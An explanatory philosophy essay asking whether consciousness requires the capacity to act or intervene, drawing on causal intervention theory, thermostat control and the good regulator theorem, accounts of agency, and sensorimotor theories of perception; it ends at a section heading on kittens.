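# Does consciousness require the power to intervene in the world?

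## What does it mean to say that consciousness requires intervention?

To be conscious is to have experiences, such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain or hearing rain on a roof. Some philosophers and scientists hold that only a being that can act, on its surroundings or at least on its own thinking, can be conscious. The idea is old. The French philosopher Maine de Biran (1766–1824) explained sleep as a suspension of the will. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience from the first-person point of view), later described the loss of consciousness similarly, as a relaxing of the will.

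The *intervention requirement* is the general claim that nothing can be conscious unless it intervenes, or can intervene, on causal processes. As stated, the claim is hard to assess because "conscious" and "intervene" each have several meanings. It is true by definition on some of these meanings and obviously false on others.

### What "conscious" means

The usual definition of consciousness comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel, 1974) proposed that a creature is conscious exactly when there is something it is like for the creature to be itself. Bats find their way by sonar, comparing their shrieks with the echoes. A zoologist can learn every detail of that mechanism without finding out how the world seems to the bat, yet few people doubt that it seems some way to the bat. "Awareness" is a synonym for consciousness in this sense. Sensitivity to a signal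 is not enough for either term to apply, since nobody thinks a smoke alarm experiences anything just because it is sensitive to smoke.

Other uses of the word "consciousness" include action in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists sentience, meaning the capacity to sense the world and respond to it. It also lists access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for the kind a mental state has when its information is available to guide what the creature does. In either sense, a being that can do nothing is by definition not conscious, so the question needs no further investigation.

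Reportability raises the same difficulty less visibly. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, call the ability to report a content the most straightforward benchmark for whether it is conscious, though one that cannot be used with infants or animals. But reporting is an action, so if consciousness consisted in being able to report, it would require the power to intervene whatever the evidence. There is some reason to think that people experience more than they can report. In 1960 George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters, and on average they could name about four of the twelve. He then played a tone just after the letters vanished, with its pitch indicating one row, and people could name the letters in whichever row it indicated. Block took this as a sign that they had experienced more than they could report, but the tone may instead alter the perception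 itself after the letters have gone. Either way, Sperling's participants could all report something, so the experiment does not show that a subject with no power of report can have experiences.

Wakefulness is also different from experience, since a person in a vivid dream has experiences while asleep. Self-consciousness, or being aware that one is aware, requires more than having experiences. If it requires an explicit concept of oneself, young children and many animals may lack it, but it would be bold to infer that they feel no pain.

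Nagel's definition of consciousness doesn't mention action. He allowed that being conscious might have implications for an organism's behavior, but he doubted it. The intervention requirement is close to the idea he doubted.

### What an intervention is

When the needle of a barometer falls, a storm often follows. Nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down with a finger, though. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, and the needle does nothing to the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward have built general accounts of causation on this difference between seeing a value and setting it, and Woodward surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. An *intervention* is a change made to one variable from outside its usual causes, so that whatever follows is due to that change.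 Pearl writes it do(x). For the barometer:

P(storm | needle low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

A low barometer reading is evidence of a storm because low air pressure causes both. Setting the needle by hand cuts its link to the pressure, so the reading is no longer evidence of a storm. In Pearl's models, every variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes, plus an error term for whatever the model leaves out. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

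Woodward's own 2003 definition specifies what "outside" means. The process that changes X must determine X's value by itself. The process and anything that causes it may affect Y only through X, and the process must leave Y's other causes unchanged. If a doctor gives patients a useless pill and they recover because being treated encourages them, she has affected their recovery by a route other than the pill, and the pill will wrongly appear to work.

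These conditions don't mention people, so a passing lorry that jolts the needle can intervene on it as well as a finger can. Earlier theories did refer to agents. Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) defined a cause as something that would give a free agent an effective means of bringing about its effect. They then had trouble with causes that no agent can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates behind the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Woodward adds that even when agents can manipulate something, a free act doesn't guarantee the right conclusion about what it causes. An experimenter may freely choose to set the needle low whenever she sees the pressure falling. The needle and the storm then stay correlated, even though the needle doesn't cause the storm.

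So intervention and action can each occur without the other, which causes problems for the requirement. If a lorry can intervene, the requirement excludes almost nothing, since any brain at least warms the skull around it. Much ordinary behaviour also fails Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Suppose someone turns up the radiator because a cold front has arrived. The cold front also cools the room through the walls, so her act is not an intervention on the radiator with respect to the room's temperature, though she is plainly acting. People who defend the requirement must therefore have *agency* in mind, the capacity to perform actions rather than merely cause effects. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency begins from a very broad sense in which agency is nearly everywhere, and in that sense the requirement would again exclude almost nothing.

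The strict notion of intervention is still useful for testing the claim. People in dreamless sleep neither act nor, it seems, experience anything, but this correlation doesn't show that they lose consciousness because they lose the power to act, just as the correlation between a barometer's needle and a storm doesn't show that the needle causes the storm. General anaesthesia doesn't settle the question either, because the drug may remove consciousness in a way that doesn't depend on removing the power to act. A better test would be do(no capacity to act), an intervention that removes the capacity to act and changes nothing else on which experience might depend. Paralysed patients are of interest because some of them come close to this condition.

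### Five versions of the requirement

The claim that consciousness requires intervention can mean at least five different things. Each is a universal claim, so a single counterexample would refute it, but each would need a different counterexample.

According to the *present-action version*, a conscious being must be acting now. A possible counterexample is a woman who lies in the dark listening to the rain. She is not moving or even deliberately holding still, which would be an action. If she hears the rain while doing nothing at all, the version is false. A defender can reply that listening is itself an action, but the claim then requires attention rather than movement.

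It is more plausible that a conscious being must be *able* to act, even when it is still. The listener is not a counterexample to this *capacity version*, because she could get up. A counterexample would have to be someone who has experiences while unable to act, and it is hard to say when someone is unable to act. A prisoner in chains still has the ability and lacks only the opportunity. A patient whose nerves no longer reach her muscles cannot move, but her brain may still issue commands to move. A defender who counts issuing these commands as acting will accept only a counterexample in which the commands have stopped too. Since anything that acts is able to act, a case that refutes the capacity version also refutes the present-action version, but not vice versa.

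The *history version* is that a conscious being must have acted at some time, for instance while its perception developed. An adult who lost the power to move last year is not a counterexample, because they moved for decades before that. A counterexample would have to be a being that has experiences but has never acted, perhaps a person who has been unable to move since before birth or a piece of brain tissue grown in a dish. *The function(s) of consciousness* gives an argument that points toward this version. An animal that interrupts or alters a sequence of reflexes will benefit only by chance unless it has information about how and when to do so, and it must learn during its life whatever evolution has not built in. But this argument is about conscious agency, and it does not show that an animal felt nothing before it learned to intervene well. The history version also conflicts with the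 claim that all action needs consciousness, because if action must come before experience, every conscious being's earliest actions were unconscious.

A further claim, the *own-action version*, is that a conscious being must distinguish what it does from what merely happens. Much of the discussion concerns reafference, the change in sensory input that a creature's own movement produces, such as the sweep of a scance across the eye when the eye turns. According to *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality*, a subject perceives the intending of an act as a cause when that intending comes to awareness through reafference, and perceives the act's consequences as an effect; consciousness comprises a sequence of such states. A person who mistakes somebody else's push for her own movement is not a counterexample, because she still makes the distinction, though incorrectly. A subject that never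 made the distinction but still felt warmth or pain would refute the claim.

On the remaining version, the *mental-action version*, a conscious being must be able to direct its own thinking or attention, whatever its body can do. Even complete paralysis would not refute this. A counterexample would be a subject who has experiences but cannot direct them, even to hold on to a thought or turn from one sound to another. Such subjects would be very hard to find even if there were many, because any test that asks them to do something, even just to imagine something, would fail to detect them.

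### What kind of requirement

To say that consciousness requires the power to intervene is to say that this power is necessary for consciousness, which does not imply that it is sufficient. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but a room full of oxygen need not be on fire. A conscious being that cannot act would refute the claim that agency is necessary for consciousness, whereas an unconscious thing that acts would refute the claim that agency is sufficient. The usual candidate for the second is a thermostat, which keeps a room near a set temperature. "Action requires consciousness" is a different claim from the intervention requirement. It means that whatever acts is conscious, so it is a claim of sufficiency and may be false even when the intervention requirement is true.

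Being evidence of consciousness is also different from being required for it. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* mentions a debate over whether agency should count as evidence of consciousness. Someone could agree that it should and still deny that consciousness requires agency, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though some fires produce no smoke.

Necessary conditions may also be causal or constitutive. A causal condition helps bring something about, as a mould helps produce a candle, which can then exist without the mould. A constitutive condition is part of what it is to be something, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. In a looser sense, a condition can be constitutive without being part of the concept. The concept of colour does not contain the concept of extension, but every patch of colour covers some area. A philosopher may consistently hold that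 experience depends on agency in this looser sense, even though Nagel's definition does not mention action.

The history version is most naturally read as a causal claim. Movement shapes an infant's perception, which may then survive the loss of movement. The history version can also be read as a constitutive claim, since some things are what they are because of their past. An atom-for-atom copy of a genuine coin is still a forgery if the mint didn't strike it. If consciousness were like that, a newly assembled exact duplicate of a living person would feel nothing until it had acted, which is much harder to believe than the causal claim.

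The word "can" in "nothing can be conscious unless" may refer to the laws of nature, as in "no signal can outrun light", or to every possible case, whatever the laws, as in "no triangle can have four sides". People who make the causal claim normally have the laws of nature in mind, and those who make the constitutive claim normally mean every possible case. A patient who has experiences but no capacity to act would refute the capacity version on either reading, since whatever happens is possible. A thought experiment about a being that could not exist under our laws bears only on the claim about every possible case, and it is weaker evidence than the patient because one must first be persuaded that the being is possible and not just that someone can tell a story about it. If a thousand patients all lost experience together with the capacity to act, and nothing else had taken away both, this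 would support a law but leave open whether things could have been otherwise.

### Two neighbouring questions

Whether a conscious being must be able to cause things is a different question from whether its consciousness does the causing. Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no effects on anything physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) recounts that in 1874 Thomas Huxley compared mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. On this view, to take an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, the brain process that causes pain also makes us wince, and the pain itself plays no part in causing the wince.

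An epiphenomenalist can accept the intervention requirement by holding that only brains that control action give rise to experience, and that the experience itself has no effects. Nagel, by contrast, did not deny that conscious states cause behaviour, but he doubted that being conscious implies anything about how a creature behaves. In *Mental causation*, Lacalli (2024) describes two arrangements that would also allow a limited consciousness without agency. In the first, a conscious sensation is a working part of a reflex. In the second, a conscious sensation conditions a reflex by changing the connections between nerve cells, without explicit memory. The animal does not choose between alternative actions in either case. Lacalli leaves open whether such reflexes exist, and the first kind is possible only if consciousness depends directly on the brain's electromagnetic field.

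Arguments against epiphenomenalism therefore do not establish that consciousness requires the power to intervene. William James argued that consciousness must affect behaviour, because natural selection could not otherwise have favoured it. Epiphenomenalists reply that selection favoured the neural causes of experience, and experience came along with them. Even if James was right, it would follow only that experience was useful to creatures that could act, not that an individual loses it when it can no longer act. Similarly, hearts spread because they pump blood around bodies, but a heart can go on beating after a surgeon removes it. Zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no experiences, do not support the requirement either. Sergent and de Vignemont use them to ask whether consciousness has any function. A zombie acts and feels nothing, so if zombies are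 possible, action is not sufficient for consciousness in every possible case, but it could still be necessary.

The other neighbouring question is how scientists intervene on brains to study consciousness. In the "zap-zip" test, a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, electrodes record the response, and a program measures how far the recording can be compressed. A response that resists compression is a sign of consciousness. NeuWrite San Diego's *Is anyone in there* (2020) considers trying such a test on isolated neural tissue. The proposal builds on *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, in which Bayne, Seth and Massimini argue that awareness may persist in pieces of cortex with no connection to the outside. NeuWrite San Diego admits that it is unclear what a positive result would mean in such tissue. Whatever it would mean, the researcher is the one intervening, and the tissue need not be able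 to act on the world.

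## When does a system control its surroundings, and when is it an agent?

*Control* means keeping a variable near a certain value by counteracting disturbances. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, yet few people would call it an agent. If consciousness required only control, thermostats would meet the requirement, so anyone who defends the requirement has to say what an agent does that a thermostat doesn't.

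### A thermostat at work

A thermostat is a *feedback controller*, a device that measures a variable, compares it with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. The variable is the temperature of the room. Suppose the set point is 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on when its sensor's reading falls to 19.5 °C, and turns it off when the room has warmed enough for the reading to reach 20.5 °C. Most thermostats leave a small gap like this between the two switching points so that the heater doesn't switch on and off too often.

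Suppose also that the room loses 0.1 °C an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, and that the heater adds 3 °C an hour when it is on. Then:

change in room temperature per hour = 3u − 0.1 × (room temperature − outdoor temperature)

Here u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. When it is 5 °C outside, a room at 20 °C cools by 1.5 °C an hour with the heater off and warms at the same rate with it on. The room takes about 40 minutes to warm from 19.5 to 20.5 °C and the same time to cool back, so the heater runs half the time. When it is −5 °C outside, the room cools by 2.5 °C an hour with the heater off. Warming now takes about two hours and cooling only 24 minutes, so the heater runs five sixths of the time. The room averages about 20 °C at both outside temperatures.

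If we disconnect the sensor and fix the heater at half power, which was right for the milder day, the heater adds 1.5 °C an hour on the colder day, while the room at first loses 2.5 °C. The room cools from 20 to 10 °C, where it is 15 degrees warmer than outdoors and loses only 1.5 °C an hour. The heater still affects the temperature, but nothing controls it any more. Even with the sensor connected, the heater has to run all the time to hold 20 °C when it is −10 °C outdoors, and in colder weather the room cools whatever the thermostat does.

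The thermostat has an advantage because it measures the room's temperature rather than the weather. Suppose another device reads an outdoor thermometer and uses the equation to calculate how long to run the heater. It does well until someone opens a window and doubles the rate at which the room loses heat. At 5 °C outside, this device still runs the heater half the time, and the room drops to 12.5 °C. The thermostat leaves the heater on continuously, which is just enough to hold the room at 20 °C. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, concludes that a controller may do better if it also measures disturbances or uses a model of its surroundings, but that it must measure the variable it controls.

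Some things hold a variable steady without being controllers. A nail can stop a plank from moving, but Kennaway doesn't count it as a controller because it draws on no source of energy to do so. Much regulation in living things is messier than a thermostat's. Byrnes, who writes about the brain's control systems, gives the example of certain neurons in the hypothalamus that help regulate hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and hormones from the full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects appetite, pain tolerance and heat production. This is feedback, but there isn't really a separate set point or a part that does the comparing.

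### Why good control hides causes

A good controller makes causes fail to correlate with their effects. A barometer presents the opposite puzzle, because its needle correlates with storms that it doesn't cause. Suppose someone spends a winter recording the daily average temperature of a room, the weather and the heater's running time, without knowing about the thermostat. The room stays at about 20 °C, so neither the heater nor the weather seems to affect it. But for every degree that it gets colder outside, the heater runs for a further thirtieth of the time. The weather affects the heater only by way of the room, but the observer would naturally conclude that the weather acts on the heater and that the room has nothing to do with either.

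Kennaway simulated a controller of this general kind. Its output O changes at a rate proportional to the error, which is the gap between the set point R and the controlled variable P. The variable is the sum of the output and a disturbance D:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The controller settled in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance varied randomly over about a second. In a run of 1,000 seconds, the variable P had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, although the output and the disturbance both directly affect P. The correlation between the disturbance and the output was −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through P. Neither more data nor small changes to the system would fix this mismatch between correlation and direct causation. Many methods for inferring causes from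 observation assume *faithfulness*, roughly the principle that there is no causation without correlation, and Kennaway concludes that these methods can't work on control systems.

Interventions work better, but they have their own difficulties. Fixing the heater at half power on the cold day shows at once that the heater matters. To set the room's temperature directly, an experimenter has to overpower the thermostat, which then no longer works normally. The thermostat cancels a weaker push as it would any other disturbance. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to the thermostat warms the sensor, so the heater runs less and the rest of the room gets *colder*. An experimenter who noticed that the heater responds to candles might look for a candle detector that doesn't exist.

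An experimenter can find a controller without knowing in advance that it is there, using what the psychologist William Powers called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter disturbs a variable in a way that should change it and, if it doesn't change, looks for something else that has moved in the opposite direction. The test is relevant to finding out what consciousness depends on, because bodies and brains contain many controllers. If a researcher removes something and experience continues as before, another process may have compensated for the loss.

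### In what sense does a thermostat model its room?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, offered a proof that good regulation requires a model of the regulated system. They inferred that a brain, insofar as it keeps its owner alive efficiently, must model its environment. If this were right, and "model" had its ordinary meaning, even simple control would involve representing the world, and a system that controls its surroundings would be closer to having a mind.

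Their set-up has a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z that depends on both. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5 °C or −5 °C outside, and the regulator can run the heater for half or five sixths of the time. Once the room has settled, its temperature is:

| | Heater on half the time | Heater on five sixths of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C outside | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| −5 °C outside | 10 °C | 20 °C |

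Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

If a regulator sets the heating by coin toss, the temperature is 20 °C half the time, 10 °C a quarter of the time and 30 °C a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the regulator matches the heating to the weather, the temperature is always 20 °C and its entropy is zero.

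The proof generalises this. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state of the system, it could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is already more likely overall. The best possible regulator therefore always produces the same outcome from the same state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and this function is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They concede that an unnecessarily complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model.

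Critics say the theorem doesn't prove what its title claims. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the original paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's structure from information about it, and the proof doesn't show that a regulator has to do that. The theorem's measure of success is also odd. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350 °F would count as a good regulator, because the outcome never varies.

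In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani shows how little the word "model" means here. If a golf green slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter, the simplest good regulator is a putter fixed at, say, 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so by the theorem's standard the putter is a model of where the hole is. A later, stricter standard in control theory requires different states of the surroundings to correspond to different states of the controller. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets this standard too, because its length varies with the height of the ground. He thinks a real model must yield predictions about the thing it models, which an agent can use to guide its actions.

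The theorem may not even cover thermostats. In the discussion of *A straightforward explanation*, Kennaway objected that a thermostat senses the outcome Z, whereas the regulator in the theorem responds to the system S. The post's author replied that one can unroll the loop into time steps. Kennaway was not convinced, because time is continuous and a room thermostat has no time steps. Conant and Ashby meant to include regulators that respond to errors, but thought them primitive because they can't act until an error has occurred. They preferred the example of a cow. When icy air blows past it, nerves in its skin sense the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

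The thermostat comes close to satisfying the equation R = h(S). Averaged over many cycles, the fraction of time the heater runs is (20 − outdoor temperature)/30, so a householder could work out from the heating bill how cold the month had been. But this relation depends on the walls and the heater as much as on the thermostat. Nothing inside the thermostat represents the weather, and it cannot predict tomorrow's.

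A newer theorem uses a different notion of model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, begin with an observer who decides what counts as success, for instance that the room stays between 19 and 25 °C. They call a device a good regulator if there is some set of joint states of device and surroundings, all of them successful, that the pair never leaves once it is in it. For each state x of the device, the observer then lists the states y of the surroundings that go with it in this set:

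ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the set}

Virgo and colleagues treat this list as the device's "belief" about its surroundings. They prove that such beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state that the old belief and the new information leave open. It may also include states that have been ruled out, as if the reasoner had forgotten something. The device's goal is always met according to its own "beliefs". Conversely, any device that an observer can interpret in this way is a good regulator.

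If the heater can cope with the weather, the theorem roughly allows us to say that the thermostat "believes" the room is between 19.5 and 25 °C while the heater is off, and between 19 and 20.5 °C while it is on. The belief changes when the sensor's reading drops to 19.5 °C. A doorstop can also be a good regulator, but it has only one state, so its belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. At the other extreme they put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The thermostat falls between the two, much nearer to the doorstop.

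Virgo and colleagues argue that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the device. An observer who chose another goal, or another set of joint states, could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a system has a point of view just because it controls something. Any argument about whether a thermostat could be aware of anything needs other grounds.

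### From control to agency

The idea that feedback explains purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour "purposeful" if it is directed at a goal, and "teleological" if it is also guided by feedback. A thermostat and a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship both behave teleologically in this sense. So does the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in short straight runs, with occasional tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so on the whole it drifts towards the source.

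Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow distinguish goal-directed behaviour that involves prediction from goal-directed behaviour that doesn't. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a rat cuts off a fleeing insect in the same way. The thermostat doesn't predict, and the bacterium responds only to how the concentration has been changing. On their account, the thermostat, the bacterium and the rat all pursue goals, but only the rat uses prediction to do so. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often pursue things that don't exist. Someone may also search the house for a key that is at the bottom of a river, and no signal from the key can be guiding the search. A defender of the account can reply that the goal is a state inside the searcher, like the setting on a dial, but then needs to explain what makes an inner state a goal.

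Donald Davidson's answer, which became the standard one in philosophy, is much more demanding. He holds that you act when what you do is intentional under at least one description, and that it is intentional when a belief and a desire of yours both make sense of it and cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. Turning on the light is intentional and alerting the burglar isn't, but you do both because they are the same event. The belief and desire must also cause the event in the right way. Suppose a man at a party means to drop his glass as a signal, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hand shakes and he drops it. His intention caused what he intended, yet he didn't drop the glass intentionally. Philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as the right way.

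On Davidson's account, a thermostat and a bacterium don't act, because they have no beliefs or desires. The rat doesn't act either, because he thought that having beliefs requires language. Others attribute beliefs to the rat, because beliefs may best explain its behavior. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food and later, away from the lever, came to associate the food with illness. Back at the lever, with no food available, they pressed less than rats for which the food had not been paired with illness. The simplest explanation is that they had learned that pressing the lever produced the food, and they no longer wanted the food. After long training, however, rats may keep pressing for food they have since learned to avoid.

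Tyler Burge thinks Davidson's account of agency requires too much. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), he argues that some organisms act without perceiving or believing anything. One of his examples is the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. On his account, action is coordinated behaviour that belongs to the whole organism and serves its needs. Digestion doesn't count, because it goes on in a part of the animal. By this standard the rat acts, and a bacterium swimming towards food is at least a good candidate. A thermostat also operates as a whole, but it doesn't act, because it has no needs.

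Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde developed similar ideas into three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must make itself a distinct individual, initiate some of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. The thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it switches the heater, but it fails the other two. Whoever describes the thermostat decides whether it includes the heater, and a freezing room need not be bad for the thermostat. A bacterium meets all three conditions because it builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, powers its own swimming, and dies if it does badly. A rat also meets all three.

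The bacterium's norm is open to question, because *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, as the biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s. Its steering follows a chemical signal whether or not this does it any good, just as a thermostat's switching follows a temperature. One can reply that evolution fixed the signal and that following it usually keeps the bacterium alive. On that view, the bacterium differs from the thermostat in its history and its vulnerability, since its steering is ordinary feedback.

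Agency may also come in several degrees and kinds. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes it along five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* means, at its lowest, keeping to certain states despite disturbances, and at its highest choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes. *Autonomy* means operating without prompting and, at higher levels, learning. *Efficacy* means affecting the world without anyone else's help. *Planning* requires having learned that some things are worth getting for the sake of others, and *intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung doesn't discuss thermostats, but one can place them by his criteria:

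| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | Higher, when it acts on the value of an outcome |
| Autonomy | Minimal; learns nothing | Minimal | High; learns new behaviour and preferences |
| Efficacy | Switches the heater unaided | Moves itself unaided | Moves itself and other things unaided |
| Planning | None | None | Probably some |
| Intentionality | None | None | Doubtful |

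Dung's account treats the thermostat and the bacterium almost the same, whereas Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde count only the bacterium as an agent. They disagree about whether it matters that the bacterium keeps itself in existence. Dung thinks that any living thing has goals in a minimal sense, but he says the same of a chess program, because describing it as trying to take the queen helps to predict its moves.

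The implications of the intervention requirement depend heavily on which account of agency its defenders choose. If feedback is enough for agency, thermostats count as agents and the requirement rules out very little. If agency requires beliefs that only language-users have, the requirement implies that rats and newborn babies feel nothing, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a definition. The accounts in between are more promising, and the capacity version of the requirement is most interesting when it means roughly the kind of agency Burge describes.

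Linking consciousness to agency also risks circularity. Some philosophers think that acting for a reason involves consciously calling the reason to mind. If agency is defined that way, agents are conscious by definition, and we learn nothing about consciousness. Dung avoids this by describing intentionality without mentioning consciousness, requiring only that a system can represent its reasons as reasons and revise them. A person can also have some of his dimensions of agency without having them all. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lacks efficacy in his sense but scores highly on all the other dimensions. Anyone who claims that consciousness requires agency therefore needs to specify which dimensions it requires.

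### Does the idea of a cause come from acting?

Some philosophers use agency to explain causation, rather than the reverse. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright held that p is a cause of q if we could bring about q by doing p. He thought we get the idea of a cause from acting and seeing what results, and couldn't have got it just by watching one thing follow another. He didn't mean that causes need people to make them work.

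An obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price answered it by comparing causes with colours. One can define a red thing as one that looks red to normal observers in normal light. This is not circular, because a child can learn from examples what looking red is without having a theory of colour. Similarly, they argued, everyone knows from their own experience what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, and can use this knowledge to explain what a cause is. They suggested that earthquakes and other causes that nobody can manipulate resemble causes that people can manipulate, such as the small-scale movements in a seismologist's model.

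Woodward is not convinced by the comparison between real earthquakes and laboratory models. A model differs from a real earthquake in nearly every obvious respect, and it is a good model because similar causes are at work in it, so one has to understand causation before one can see the resemblance. His own account needs no agents, so it covers earthquakes without this comparison. Woodward accepts that his account is also circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. But saying what counts as an intervention on X requires some causal knowledge but not knowledge of whether X causes Y, so the account can still guide an experiment. He also allows that people's interest in changing things may explain why they have the idea of a cause at all.

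If von Wright, Menzies and Price are right, a creature that has never acted would lack the idea of a cause, or would at least have to get it some other way. Lacking that idea wouldn't rule out experiences, since a creature can be in pain without knowing what a cause is. Their argument also assumes experience, because it starts from what acting is like for the person who acts. It doesn't show that everyone who acts knows that they are intervening, since knowing this takes more than acting. If Woodward is right instead, nothing follows about minds.

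Michael Dummett imagined intelligent trees that can observe the world but can't act in it. Philosophers have argued over whether such trees could tell causes from effects, and an agency theorist has reason to say they couldn't. Both sides accept that the trees can observe the world. A defender of the intervention requirement has to deny this, and needs an argument about perception to do so. No theory of causation provides one.

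## Does perceptual experience depend on being able to act?

If the sensorimotor theory of perception is right, Dummett's trees could not see anything. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) proposes that seeing is a way of exploring one's surroundings, and that it draws on practical knowledge of how sensation changes with movement. Noë developed the theory in his book *Action in Perception* (2004). His *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006) compares perceiving to the way a blind person taps around a cluttered room and takes in its layout bit by bit. Pace's (2005) review of the book, also titled *Action in Perception*, contrasts this idea with traditional theories, on which perception supplies input to action and thought but is not itself a kind of action.

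### How a tilted plate looks round

O'Regan and Noë use the term *sensorimotor contingencies* for the rules that govern how sensory stimulation changes as the perceiver moves. Some of these rules depend on the sense organ. Turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina and blinking wipes it out, but neither changes what reaches the ears. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë think that these rules, not the particular nerves involved, make seeing different from hearing. Other rules depend on the object, such as how its image changes when the perceiver looks at it from another angle.

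Take a round plate lying on a table. From a reasonable distance, the shape of its image is roughly:

apparent height / apparent width = sin(viewing angle)

The viewing angle is the angle between the line of sight and the table. At 30°, the plate's image is an oval half as high as it is wide. An oval card with the same proportions, propped up to face the viewer squarely, would produce the same image. If the viewer stands up, increasing the viewing angle to 60°, the plate's image becomes rounder, with a height-to-width ratio of 0.87, while the card's becomes flatter, with a ratio of 0.43. According to the sensorimotor theory, the plate looks round and the card looks oval even before the viewer stands up, because the viewer implicitly knows how each image would change.

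Hardly anyone could state the formula, so this knowledge is a skill rather than a set of facts. Using it doesn't require constant movement. O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from Donald MacKay, in which someone holds a bottle without moving their hand. The skin soon sends very little information, but the person still feels a bottle because their brain is ready for what they would feel if the hand slid up to the neck. O'Regan and Noë also write that a perceiver must currently be exploring its environment and exercising its mastery of the rules. That sounds like the present-action version of the intervention requirement, but the bottle example suggests they mean the weaker claim that the perceiver must be using the knowledge and not just storing it.

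Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, objects that perceivers don't need to move even to acquire this knowledge. Someone who sat still and watched plates turn could learn how round things look from every angle. Prinz adds that there are good models of how the visual system could work out an object's shape from a single image, using features such as its corners. If he is right, something that had eyes but could never move could still see a plate as round.

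Mastering the rules is also not enough for awareness, as O'Regan and Noë accept. A missile that keeps an aeroplane in its sights has mastered the rules for tracking aeroplanes. A driver deep in conversation adjusts to the car ahead without noticing that it is red. On their account, the driver becomes aware of the red by using it in thinking, planning or speaking. This is close to Block's access consciousness, so their account may connect awareness with action partly by definition.

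### From shaping perception to being part of it

The theory's argument for an intervention requirement has four premises:

1. People perceive more than their current stimulation contains. A plate looks round although its image is oval.
2. Practical knowledge of how stimulation would change with movement makes up the difference.
3. Only a being that can move, or has moved, can have this knowledge.
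4. The knowledge is part of the perceptual experience and doesn't merely help to cause it.

It follows that only a being that can move, or has moved, can have perceptual experiences. Premise 4 moves the argument from "action shapes perception" to "action is part of perception". Without that premise, movement might only train the visual system, which could then produce experiences by itself. Premise 3 doesn't rule this out, because it is only about how the knowledge arises.

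The conclusion is also limited to perception. A being that felt pain but perceived nothing around it would still be conscious, so anyone who holds that all consciousness requires the power to intervene in the world needs a further argument that no such being is possible.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

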